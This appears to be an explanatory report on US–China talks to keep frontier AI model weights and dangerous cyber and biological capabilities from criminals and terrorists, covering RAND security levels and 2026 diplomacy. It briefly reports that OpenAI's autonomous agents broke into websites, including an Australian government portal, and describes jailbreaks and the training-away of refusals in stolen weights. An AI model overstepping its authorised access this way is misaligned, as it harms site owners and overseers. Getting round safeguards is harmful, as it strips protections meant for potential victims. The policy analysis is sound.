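# US–China cooperation to keep dangerous AI capabilities and stolen model weights from non-state actors

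## What model weights are and why their theft matters

US–China cooperation against AI theft aims to keep the most capable AI models away from criminals, terrorists and others who act for no government, but most of it has not yet been put into practice. In September 2026 the two countries agreed to hold government talks on AI and to set up a direct line for reporting serious AI incidents. Beyond that there are proposals, and precedents from other fields that may or may not apply to AI. A thief would want an AI company's model weights, the file of numbers that determines how its model responds.

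A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, repeatedly predicts the next fragment of a word in a text. The program that runs it turns the text into numbers, combines them through many layers with other numbers called weights, and produces a probability for every possible next fragment. Training adjusts the weights, using an enormous body of text, until the model predicts well. Everything the model has learned, from French grammar to the usual mistakes in setting up a web server, is in the weights. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the American research organisation RAND, estimated that the weights of a frontier model (one of the most capable at a given time) take up terabytes, which is large for a file but fits easily on a shelf of hard drives.

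A copy of that file runs exactly as the original does. Copying leaves the original in place, so a developer may not notice the theft, and anyone with one copy can make many more. The thief also avoids the expense of training. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, compared with less than half a cent to run a model for a thousand word fragments. Those prices are out of date, but the gap between training and running costs is the reason to steal weights. Besides computing power, the holder needs only the architecture, the plan of how the model's layers fit together. RAND thought the architecture was harder to keep secret than the weights and could perhaps be deduced from them.

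*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that a company's research methods are scattered across code, documents, conversations and people's heads, while weights can be kept as a single digital object on a few secured servers. Weights are the most complete thing to steal, but keeping them in so few places makes them one of the easier things to guard, although guarding them is still not easy.

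### What the developer loses

A developer that keeps a model's weights on its own machines has several ways to stop customers from using the model to do harm. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the safeguards for GPT-6 Astra, the company's flagship model. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful requests and uses separate programs, called classifiers, to detect abuse that gets past the refusals. The company also looks for suspicious use after the fact and acts against it. Accounts that look risky get a model that refuses more, and only a small group of testers had access to the most advanced cyber abilities at first. The layers matter because no single safeguard is fully reliable. In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, Astra still complied about one time in twelve.

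Of these safeguards, a stolen copy keeps only the refusals, because only they are in the weights, and the new owner can train them away. Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper, writing in The Wire China in 2026, cite research in which people with small computing budgets and varying expertise pushed freely downloadable models towards biological and cyber harm. The same methods should work on stolen weights, since they don't depend on the developer having released the model. The developer can't see the prompts given to a stolen copy or ban the people using it. If it later discovers that the model is more dangerous than it believed, it can withdraw the model from its own customers but not from anyone holding a stolen copy. By 2024 RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time had leaked irreversibly; its notes point to a Meta model in 2023 and one from the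 French company Mistral in January 2024.

Criminals already work to escape this kind of supervision. In the summer of 2026, researchers at the security firm Symantec ran a decoy that posed as an unprotected AI service, and an attack tool sent its full working instructions to the decoy. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (2026) reports that the tool looked for AI models other people had left exposed on the internet and used them to plan and carry out break-ins, for up to 100,000 steps without asking a human. Using a stranger's model left the stranger with the bill, hid the operators and spared them the account bans a provider would impose.

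But those operators stole access to models rather than the weights themselves. An owner who notices can end that access by cancelling the key or closing the port. To get a commercial model to cooperate, the operators also had to wrap their requests in an elaborate jailbreak, part of which cast the model as a fictional companion devoted to them. Someone who had a copy of the weights, with the refusals trained out, would not need a jailbreak.

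Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, paused the first stage of training on a new top-class model for more than a month to strengthen its protection against theft of weights and other intellectual property. It disclosed the pause in its filing to go public, according to a Reuters report relayed by the Bulgarian news page Таралеж in *Anthropic повече от месец е спряла обучението на нов модел*.

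### Theft, open release and distillation

Outsiders can get a model's abilities without theft, because many developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Examples include DeepSeek's models and Moonshot's Kimi models in China, and OpenAI's gpt-oss and Google's Gemma in the United States. Users can alter these models and run them with little or no oversight, much as a thief could. Unlike theft, publication is the developer's choice, so the developer can test the model first and hold it back if the tests go badly. RAND left published models out of its study because there is no value in guarding particular copies once anyone can download the weights.

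Distillation copies a model's abilities without taking its weights. The imitator sends the model many questions through its public interface, collects the answers and trains a second model to produce similar ones. The second model has its own weights and learns only what the answers contain. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent company Alphabet all accuse Chinese developers of doing this. Lohn (2026), in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, testimony to a US congressional commission, thought it uncertain whether US statutes on computer fraud, digital copyright or economic espionage forbid it. Distillation should be a poor way to extract the answers a developer most wants to withhold, because every question is subject to the developer's refusals and classifiers, but a determined imitator may not need those answers to build a capable model.

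The routes differ most in what remains possible afterwards:

| Route | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|
| Theft of weights | Close the hole, warn others and help investigators, but change nothing about the copy. |
| Open release | Publish a safer version and stop distributing the old one, while every existing download goes on working. |
| Distillation | Ban the accounts, limit or alter what the interface returns, and keep full control of the original, though none of the imitation. |

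### Dangerous capabilities: cyberattack

How much the theft of model weights matters depends on what the model can do. A dangerous capability is one that could help someone cause large-scale harm, and governments worry most about cyberattacks and help with biological or chemical weapons. In VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, Sella Nevo, a co-author of RAND's early work on weights, called it "eminently plausible" that models would have significant national security importance within two years, and he was roughly right about cyberattacks.

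OpenAI grades its models under its Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that the framework sets the safeguards a model needs according to what it can do. A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can either find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. On 1 September it concluded that Astra had, the first of its models to do so. In one test, Astra built an attack on a hardened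 browser that ran commands on the underlying computer as soon as the browser opened a web file.

A company's assessment of its own product needs an outside check, and the security firm Irregular did one. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* concludes that offensive use of the model could pose meaningful risk to real systems, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. That seems hard to reconcile with a threshold worded around hardened targets. The developer and Irregular may have tested different systems or meant different things by "hardened".

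In April 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had held back from general release, on a 32-step attack against a simulated company network. AISI estimated that the attack would take a human expert 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, the first model to do so. The network was weakly defended and nobody was monitoring it. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that by May a newer version of Mythos was completing the attack in 6 of 10 attempts.

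AISI spent five months building a harder cyber range, Zero Energy, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. It predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that both OpenAI models had solved it in every run they completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The models started with a connection to the network but no login for it, and had to gain administrative control of the research division. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

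AISI considers these figures "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Some test conditions, however, favoured the models. The range had automated protection on its computers but no security staff to respond. AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials because it did not work well in the simulation. A badly configured router let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reported that Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team.

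AISI ran the models with their cyber safeguards disabled, so the test is a much better guide to what a thief could do with the weights than to what a customer can do with the public service.

Attacks outside the laboratory have so far been more conventional. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* reports that the NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, but that these exploited weaknesses that were not new and the tools gave attackers no abilities that ordinary criminals lacked before. The tools did make attacks faster, more persistent and cheaper. For a gang short of skilled people, those changes may matter most.

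### Dangerous capabilities: biology and chemistry

The evidence on biological weapons is thinner and mixed. Kyle Chan, in Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, a set of essays by American and Chinese participants in an unofficial dialogue, warns that models without adequate guardrails could guide a non-expert step by step through obtaining materials and making a harmful agent. Making one still takes laboratory work, which *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) examined in a randomised trial. Laboratory novices with access to the language models of mid-2025 did not do significantly better than novices who had only the internet. The trial is good evidence against the claim that any model turns an amateur into a weapon-maker, but weaker evidence about the models of late 2026.

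Anthropic is more worried, though about a different sort of user. Its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (the account of testing that a developer publishes with a model) concludes that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic also judged that the model had not crossed its CB-2 threshold, which concerns help with novel chemical or biological weapons. These findings are compatible with the trial's, since a model may be of little use to someone without laboratory experience but of real use to a trained, well-funded team. Few such teams exist outside governments. Qi Haotian, one of the Chinese contributors to the Brookings essays, adds that AI tools for biological design become most dangerous when combined with weak laboratory oversight and materials that cross borders easily. On present evidence, the case for treating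 stolen weights as a security problem therefore rests mainly on cyberattack. The biological risk is less certain but potentially far worse.

### Non-state actors, and why two countries

A non-state actor is a person or group not acting for a government, such as a criminal gang, a terrorist network, or an employee who steals files. The line between state and non-state actors isn't always clear. Qi points out that models, data, cloud services and skilled people move through networks that both governments and private groups use, and that private companies and individual developers often stand between the two.

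The question falls mainly to the United States and China. Their laboratories develop and operate the vast majority of the world's top AI models, Chan writes, and the most powerful clusters of AI computers are in the same two countries. Other countries also develop models, as the French leak in RAND's notes shows. But a rule that bound only American or only Chinese developers would leave out the other country's models. Chan calls the likely result "safety arbitrage", in which a malicious user picks the least restrictive system in either country. Governments already test foreign models for this reason. In July 2026 British and American government testers published NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which measured, among other things, how well that Chinese model turns a known software flaw into a working attack. Stolen weights can also be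 used across borders. Weights taken from a company in either country can run on computers in a third country and be used to attack targets such as hospitals in the United States or China.

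## Why both governments are interested, and what they have agreed

For more than a year after he returned to office in January 2025, President Trump showed little interest in discussing AI safety with China. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, told the Los Angeles Times that he had urged the incoming team to continue the talks he had started, and that he found its view "far more laissez-faire". This changed in spring 2026, after Anthropic revealed Claude Mythos Preview. By May, administration officials were looking for a channel for talking to Beijing about AI.

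### Washington's reasons

Mythos, an Anthropic model, caused alarm because it exposed serious flaws in other people's software, and banks and other companies hurried to repair their networks. Officials feared that criminal or terrorist groups would use it to disrupt markets and the global financial system, according to a Reuters report of 14 May carried by the South African site TechCentral. The US Treasury was helping the country's 11 largest banks patch their systems and planned to help smaller ones. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected similar jumps in ability from Google and OpenAI, so securing Mythos alone would not have removed the threat.

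Most of the flaws Mythos had found were still unrepaired in early May, according to *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, a Geopolitechs analysis by a participant in Track II dialogues (unofficial talks between experts from the two countries). Anthropic therefore could not publish the details, and it limited the model to its own researchers, a few partners and vetted security specialists. Anyone who had stolen the weights that month could have used the model to look for the same flaws before they were fixed.

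On 24 April, a Treasury official told reporters that the coming summit in Beijing would cover AI safety and threats from non-state actors. During the summit, Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol of best practices to keep such actors from exploiting the most powerful models. Afterwards he described the planned talks as "aimed at halting proliferation of powerful AI models" to non-state actors, as quoted in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, from a newsletter on AI safety in China.

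He told CNBC that Beijing was interested in guardrails because the United States was ahead, that he did not think the discussions would be happening if China led, and that keeping the lead was of the utmost importance. This account of Chinese motives deserves some caution, since it comes from an American official speaking to an American audience, but it has some support. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden, told the Los Angeles Times that many Chinese technologists were impressed by Mythos "to the point of despair". In *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, an AFP report in The Straits Times, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution makes a different and perhaps safer claim about Washington's willingness to talk, not Beijing's. Chan argues that Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more room at home to approve the talks.

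Geopolitechs comes close to reversing Bessent's argument by suggesting that Washington felt the urgency because its lead was short. It cites several estimates from that spring. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, reportedly put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the best American models. The research group Epoch AI estimated an average lag of about seven months, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought Chinese developers might be six to twelve months behind Mythos. If those figures were roughly right, American controls alone would keep Mythos-like abilities from criminals for a year at most, after which criminals could look for them in a Chinese model. Any rule that made American companies wait for a government review before release would also help Chinese companies catch up, unless they had to wait too. The two arguments are compatible, because a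 government can feel far enough ahead to negotiate safely without feeling able to manage the problem alone.

### Beijing's reasons

The Chinese government has said less about its reasons. On 7 May, when a reporter asked who would lead for China in AI talks, the foreign ministry replied that it had no information. After the summit it announced a dialogue without saying what it would cover. Before the summit, Xie Feng, the Chinese ambassador in Washington, had said he wanted the two countries to compete over safety and to "check brakes before setting off", which suggests an interest in how developers build and test their systems as well as in who gets hold of them.

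Xi Jinping's clearest stated reason for cooperation is to ensure that AI always remains under human control. When he met Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November, he called for closer communication and coordination to that end and to guard against AI's safety risks, according to the official Xinhua account carried by the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (2026). By then, OpenAI had acknowledged that its autonomous agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) had broken into websites, including an Australian government data portal. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, pointed out that if American or Chinese agents got into the other country's sensitive infrastructure, neither government would have an obvious way to show that it had not ordered an attack. Both governments therefore have a reason to want a direct line for such incidents, apart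 from any concern about theft.

Officials told the Los Angeles Times that Beijing shared the alarm over Mythos. This is probably because Chinese banks and power companies also run on software with undiscovered flaws, though that explanation is inferred from China's position. Geopolitechs reports that American experts make a similar point in the Track II meetings, saying that if the first serious AI incident began in the United States, its effects would soon reach China.

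Several Chinese scholars said much the same in the week of the summit. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University warned that AI was giving non-state actors the ability to carry out cyber and biological attacks. Her colleague Sun Chenghao listed misuse by terrorists among the cross-border risks the two countries should assess. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, an old and well-regarded think tank, cited Mythos as an example of how quickly AI abilities were advancing. These sources influence the debate around the government but do not speak for it, a caveat included in the newsletter that collected their views.

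Status matters to Beijing as well. The same think tank argued that only China and the United States had the capacity and convening power to establish effective international rules, and an invitation to talk treats China as one of the two countries whose agreement matters most. But Beijing doesn't want to appear to be excluding other countries. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University insisted that AI governance must include developing countries, and Geopolitechs notes that a pact between the two powers could be hard to reconcile with China's support for United Nations processes. Cai also said China would not accept being brought into risk-assessment frameworks that the United States had defined alone. Bessent had told CNBC in the same week that Washington would put in "US best practices, US values" and then roll them out to the world.

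The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026) reports that on 28 September China described dialogue with the United States as an important route to advancing AI. An official in Beijing could therefore value the talks partly for what they might do for Chinese AI development, and give security a lower priority.

### Preventing misuse and protecting weights

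There is good evidence that the US government wants to prevent the misuse of AI, and fair evidence that the Chinese government does too. The evidence that both want to protect model weights is much weaker. A government can want to keep terrorists from misusing AI without having thought much about how companies secure their servers.

Bessent's phrase about halting proliferation comes closest, but it could cover published models as well as stolen ones, and Washington seems to have had publication in mind at least as much as theft. A Wall Street Journal report, as summarised by Geopolitechs, listed three possible subjects for the talks: models that behave unexpectedly, autonomous military systems, and attacks by non-state actors using powerful open-source tools, which they would not need to steal.

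By November Bessent was blaming Chinese models directly. He told CNBC that any AI-based attack "comes from these, the Chinese models" (quoted in Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'*). This is literally false, since OpenAI had admitted to break-ins by its own agents, but it suggests his priorities. If he believes that the danger comes from Chinese models, he will probably care more about how Chinese companies test and publish them than about theft.

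Chinese discussion of weights is mainly about protecting them from Americans. Checking whether a frontier model is safe can require access to its weights, training data and code, and some Chinese experts worry that joint evaluations would become a way to collect intelligence on Chinese companies. Geopolitechs expects Beijing to treat such deep inspection as a red line. The worry at least shows that these experts consider some Chinese weights worth guarding. Cai warned against using AI security as an all-purpose reason to restrict open-source models. A government that took her advice would still let companies publish weights, which anyone could then get without stealing them.

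Beijing arguably still has reason to care about theft. The models it would least want criminals to have may well be American ones with unpublished weights, such as Mythos. China can't guard those weights itself, so it would gain if Anthropic and OpenAI guarded them well. The United States would likewise gain from strong security at any Chinese company that kept a dangerous model closed. This argument is about the two countries' interests, not their stated negotiating positions or whatever Chinese regulators already require of developers.

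### From Lima to the Beijing summit

The United States and China reached their first AI agreement, which concerned nuclear weapons, when Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru, in November 2024. This was about six months after a disappointing official meeting on AI in Geneva. The Los Angeles Times describes a commitment to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons, while the newsletter describes an agreement on the importance of human control over them. The newsletter's narrower version is probably more accurate, since Sun Chenghao treats human control as the existing consensus and calls a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic. Under that version, a person must make the decision, but software may still help to sort warnings or carry messages.

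Sullivan valued the Lima statement mostly as a precedent, "a breaking of the seal", but it is a limited precedent for protecting weights. Each president made a promise about his own country's arsenal, which he commands, and neither needed to learn anything about the other's systems to make it. Most of the weights worth stealing belong to private companies, so a promise to protect them would depend on what those companies do. A promise to warn of a theft would mean giving information to a rival. Sun proposed extending the statement to other nuclear powers and working out its details, which would strengthen it but would not address the theft of weights.

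The two governments held no further official talks on AI for well over a year, until the Beijing summit of 13 to 15 May 2026. On the Sunday before the summit, a senior American official told reporters that the White House wanted a channel of communication on AI but had not decided what form it should take or how formal it should be. After the summit, the Chinese foreign ministry announced that the two presidents had held a constructive exchange on AI and agreed to set up a dialogue between the governments. Bessent named the future talks on "AI protocols", trade and investment as the summit's three most important achievements.

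The two sides left Beijing with an agreement to hold talks. Bessent said the talks would aim to keep powerful models from non-state actors, but China's announcement did not include that aim. He also said they could start within four to eight weeks, but China did not officially confirm this timetable. The talks started after about four months.

### September: the first session and the two announcements

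The first session took place in the United States in September, during the eighth round of the two countries' trade consultations. China's commerce ministry said on 24 September that the lead officials, Vice Premier He Lifeng and Bessent, had held the first dialogue on AI under the trade consultation mechanism. 每日经济新闻's *商务部：在中美经贸磋商机制下，双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026), a report by a Chinese business newspaper, gives the statement in full, and Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) gives it in English. The statement discusses tariff cuts, a trade council and an investment council at some length before it turns to AI. About the AI session, the ministry said only that the two sides would stay in close contact through the same mechanism.

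Bessent gave more detail, saying that senior officials would meet again in Shenzhen in November to discuss AI risks and how to communicate about safety incidents, according to *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026) in the American edition of the Hong Kong newspaper 星島日報. The arrangements would include an emergency hotline, and the aim was a common view of major risks. One example was agents that escape control, whereas four months earlier, in May, Bessent had talked about keeping models away from non-state actors.

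Bessent and He meet regularly and have their leaders' attention, and Bessent's department had already dealt with the banks after Mythos appeared. But both are economic officials, while protecting weights is mostly a job for security specialists, and catching thieves is a job for police and intelligence services. Trade disputes could also disrupt the dialogue because it runs through the trade consultations, and the two countries' trade truce lasts only until 10 January 2027 (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

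Xi visited Washington a few days after the September session. The White House published its account of what the presidents had agreed on 25 September, and China published its own on 26 September. AFP compared the two and found similar outcomes but different vocabulary. The Trump administration calls AI "super intelligence", or SI, and the White House said that both leaders had agreed to use that term. The Chinese foreign ministry kept using "AI". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) is the source for the American wording on the date of the next exchange.

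| Subject | White House | Chinese foreign ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | Super Intelligence Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | Risks and benefits of "super intelligence" | An exchange of views on the "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Incident channel | Similar to the Chinese wording, with "SI" for "AI" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |
| Next exchange | By November | In November |

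The difference over the name is probably harmless. A difference over what counts as an incident would matter more, and the passages that reporters quoted do not define the term. Stephen Wu, an investment fund founder who had no part in the talks but was asked for comment by AFP, wanted to know whether the text covered a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and who would staff each end of the line. If the theft of a model's weights is not an incident, neither government has agreed to tell the other about one. The quoted passages mention risks, benefits and incidents, but not theft of weights or Bessent's aim of keeping models from non-state actors.

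玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, gave some idea of what China wanted next. Someone on the Chinese side of the negotiations told the account that time had been very short in September and that the two countries planned to take up specific problems in November. *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* predicted that negotiators would first try to agree how to classify and grade AI risks, including which situations count as a major risk. They would then settle which incidents to report, how soon, with what information, and what should happen if a government failed to report one. They would also discuss bringing in more countries.

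The account covers incidents in which models go out of control or escape. It does not list theft, but the two sides could naturally add it in their work on grading risks, since they would only have to agree that a dangerous model in criminal hands is a major risk. The idea of consequences for failing to report also goes well beyond the wording quoted from the September announcements. Either government seems unlikely to accept such consequences soon, given how little they have agreed about what to report.

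### November: a speech, a summit and an unreported exchange

Bessent set out American expectations for the dialogue in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November. He said it was meant to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings between the two systems. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, and he repeated that they had agreed on a direct channel for serious incidents. He also told the audience to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the countries. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a Reuters report of the speech, does not mention non-state actors or stolen models.

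Testing models before release would help with part of the problem, but weights are worth stealing as soon as training has made the model capable. An agreement that covered only testing would not protect the weights from theft before release.

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Xi made his remarks on human control at this meeting. The two leaders also decided to draw up an action plan for what Beijing calls a constructive relationship of strategic stability, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). Xi praised the results of the two governments' cooperation against drugs and against telephone and online fraud, but he did not connect that work with AI.

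The most specific AI outcome was announced only orally. On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. The lack of a written text matters because Bessent described the commitment in two ways in the same interview, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. One version requires human involvement in "any military decisions" that AI makes, which would cover routine work such as picking out targets in drone footage. The other requires it before any "major military operation", which might leave most of that work to machines. Xinhua's summary of Xi's remarks supports the general idea that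 people should stay in control but includes no specific promise about military decisions.

Trump's own account was even vaguer. At a White House press conference on the same day, he said that the leaders had agreed on some "joint guardrails", and he told Fox News that both countries wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" and would work on them together. The Epoch Times asked the White House for details of what the leaders had agreed but had received no reply by publication. Trump had also said he opposed any form of "globalist regulation" of AI, so it is hard to know what he would accept. Even in Bessent's broader version, the military promise concerns what the two armed forces do with AI. Like the Lima statement, it does not require anyone to guard a model or report one missing.

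The exchange promised for November seems to have been separate from the leaders' meeting. On 24 November, five days after Shenzhen, a caption on 财新网, the site of the Chinese business magazine Caixin, still described the next dialogue as set for November. The caption accompanied *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article in which Gilad Abiri argued that the two sides should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 (United Daily News), reported that the two sides had confirmed a session for 27 November and were preparing its agenda and participant list through the trade consultations.

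No other outlet appears to have given that date, and news coverage up to 4 December shows no sign that the session took place or produced anything. It may have been delayed, as the first session was after May, or it may have taken place without publicity. The Taiwanese site reported that the two sides had agreed in September only to meet again in the fourth quarter of the year, in which case a December session would still be on time. There is also no public sign that the incident channel has started operating. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December, at the summit of the Group of 20 large economies in Miami.

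## Who could steal model weights and who could use them

Bessent aims to keep powerful models from non-state actors, which assumes that such groups could get hold of one. A group's ability to steal a model depends on its skills and how well the developer guards the weights. Once it has the weights, its ability to use them depends mostly on the computers it can rent. Using stolen weights is much easier than stealing them, so one successful thief could supply many groups that could never have stolen the weights themselves.

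### RAND's scale of attackers

Most discussion of this problem uses a scale from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including security staff from frontier AI companies and government specialists, and sorted attackers into five classes by the people, time and money available for a single operation. For each class, they described a security level, from SL1 to SL5, that would probably stop it.

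| Attackers | What they can put into one operation | Level meant to stop them |
|---|---|---|
| Amateurs, such as hobbyist hackers | One person with some security training, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1 |
| Lone professional hackers, and skilled groups making a low-priority attempt | One broadly capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2 |
| Crime syndicates, well-resourced terrorist groups, industrial spies and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; an insider has far less money and skill but already has access | SL3 |
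| Intelligence agencies and leading state-sponsored groups, in standard operations | 100 people with varied skills, a year, up to $10 million, and state resources such as legal cover | SL4 |
| The most capable states, in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion, and infrastructure built over decades | SL5 |

The strongest non-state groups are in the same class as crime syndicates, so SL3 is meant to stop them. That class includes both a gang of ten professionals with a million dollars and a single disgruntled employee. RAND grouped them because defending against either costs about the same, although the defences only partly overlap. SL2 does not cover insiders, whom RAND called one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. Hackers who work both for a government and for themselves are hard to place on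 the scale because they may use a state's tools for private crimes.

Even at SL3, a company should expect to stop such attackers only most of the time. RAND's experts largely agreed about what amateurs, criminals and insiders could do, but they disagreed sharply about states. Some thought SL3 measures would be enough against everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. The scale is therefore more reliable for criminals and terrorists than for intelligence services.

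In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the scale to cover the research methods behind AI models and kept its five classes of attacker. They also noted that weights can reveal some of the methods used to make them, so someone who steals the weights may learn something about building the next model.

Other recent work focuses on SL5, which RAND said in 2024 was not yet possible. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes a project in which more than 50 participants, including decision-makers from AI companies and chip suppliers, are developing a roadmap and a standard for reaching that level. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort with the same goal. Both mainly address theft by states. A company that reached SL5 would have far more protection against a criminal gang than RAND thought necessary.

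### How a thief could get in

RAND listed 38 ways to attack a company to reach its model weights. Attackers had already used most of them against other kinds of targets. Many begin with a password that the attacker has stolen or tricked an employee into revealing. Others exploit software flaws, which can be years old. The SamSam ransomware gang attacked computers between 2015 and 2018 through flaws identified by 2012, and had reportedly earned $5.9 million by 2018. The breach of LastPass, a company that stores people's passwords, started with a flaw in a media program on an employee's personal computer. A fix had been available for more than two years.

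A thief can also go through a supplier, such as a contractor with access to the company's systems or an outside developer whose code the company uses. An insider can copy files for money, out of resentment or under threat. Someone may break into a building or get hold of a device that an employee has taken off site. RAND judged that only eight of the 38 methods were within reach of states but not of criminals or insiders.

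Strong protection against one of these routes does not make up for a weakness in another. Secure software, for example, is little help if a spare copy of the weights sits on a poorly guarded machine. RAND's experts were especially worried about insiders but disagreed about how far to restrict their access. Some insisted that no more than a few dozen people should be allowed to handle the weights, while others thought such a drastic cut unnecessary or unworkable.

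Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked experts a similar question about the theft of research methods. The experts thought even amateurs could use several routes, including exposed passwords, badly configured systems and former employees. These routes depend on mistakes by the defender, which could also give someone trying to steal weights their initial access, although nobody can pass on a terabyte of numbers in conversation as they could a research idea.

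### What the developers claim

Anthropic makes the clearest public claim about protecting weights from non-state attackers. It introduced security measures for this purpose when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists limits on how fast data can leave the company's systems, control over the software on staff computers, a process for managing changes to its systems, and a requirement that two people authorise sensitive actions. The company expected its first attempt to be imperfect. It later paused training to improve protection against theft, which suggests that it no longer considered its existing measures sufficient for its best models.

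An earlier version of Anthropic's safety policy required an assessment of whether the company was "highly protected against non-state attackers" trying to steal weights. This standard may not have covered the same people as SL3, although the two sound similar. Future of Life Institute (2025), which assesses AI companies' safety practices, noted that Anthropic's standard specified which attackers it did and did not cover. It probably did not fully cover insiders. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi's commentary on the policy that replaced it in 2026, lists protection against insider threats as something Anthropic's security must now provide.

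The new policy also recommends that the whole industry guard against insiders up to and including the chief executive, and refers to RAND's SL4. Anthropic has not promised to do all this alone. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, explains that Anthropic now thinks some commitments make sense only if other companies match them, because otherwise it might fall behind. If this reasoning is right, it applies to Chinese competitors as well as American ones and is one of the better arguments for a common minimum standard.

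OpenAI has been less specific. In its account of the safeguards for GPT-6 Astra, it names two ways the model could cause severe cyber harm (people could misuse it, or it could take actions nobody had authorised), but does not say which attackers the weights are safe from. In August 2026 SecurityWeek reported that OpenAI had improved its protection of weights while developing Astra and had strictly limited network connections. These are probably real improvements, but without knowing how well the weights were protected before, it is hard to say whether a crime syndicate could still steal them.

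A plain statement of this kind from Google DeepMind is even harder to find. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compares twelve company policies, including Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. It lists the protection of weights as one of their common elements. A policy about what a company will do when its models become dangerous is useful, but it is weaker than a claim that the company can already withstand a particular kind of attacker.

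*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 newsletter essay, estimates that frontier AI companies are at roughly SL3, which is about the level of protection RAND considered necessary against non-state groups. But *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, mentions that researchers sometimes still keep weights on their own laptops. RAND gives keeping weights only on servers as an example of an SL2 measure, so a company that allowed weights on laptops would lack a basic protection, even if its other defences were good.

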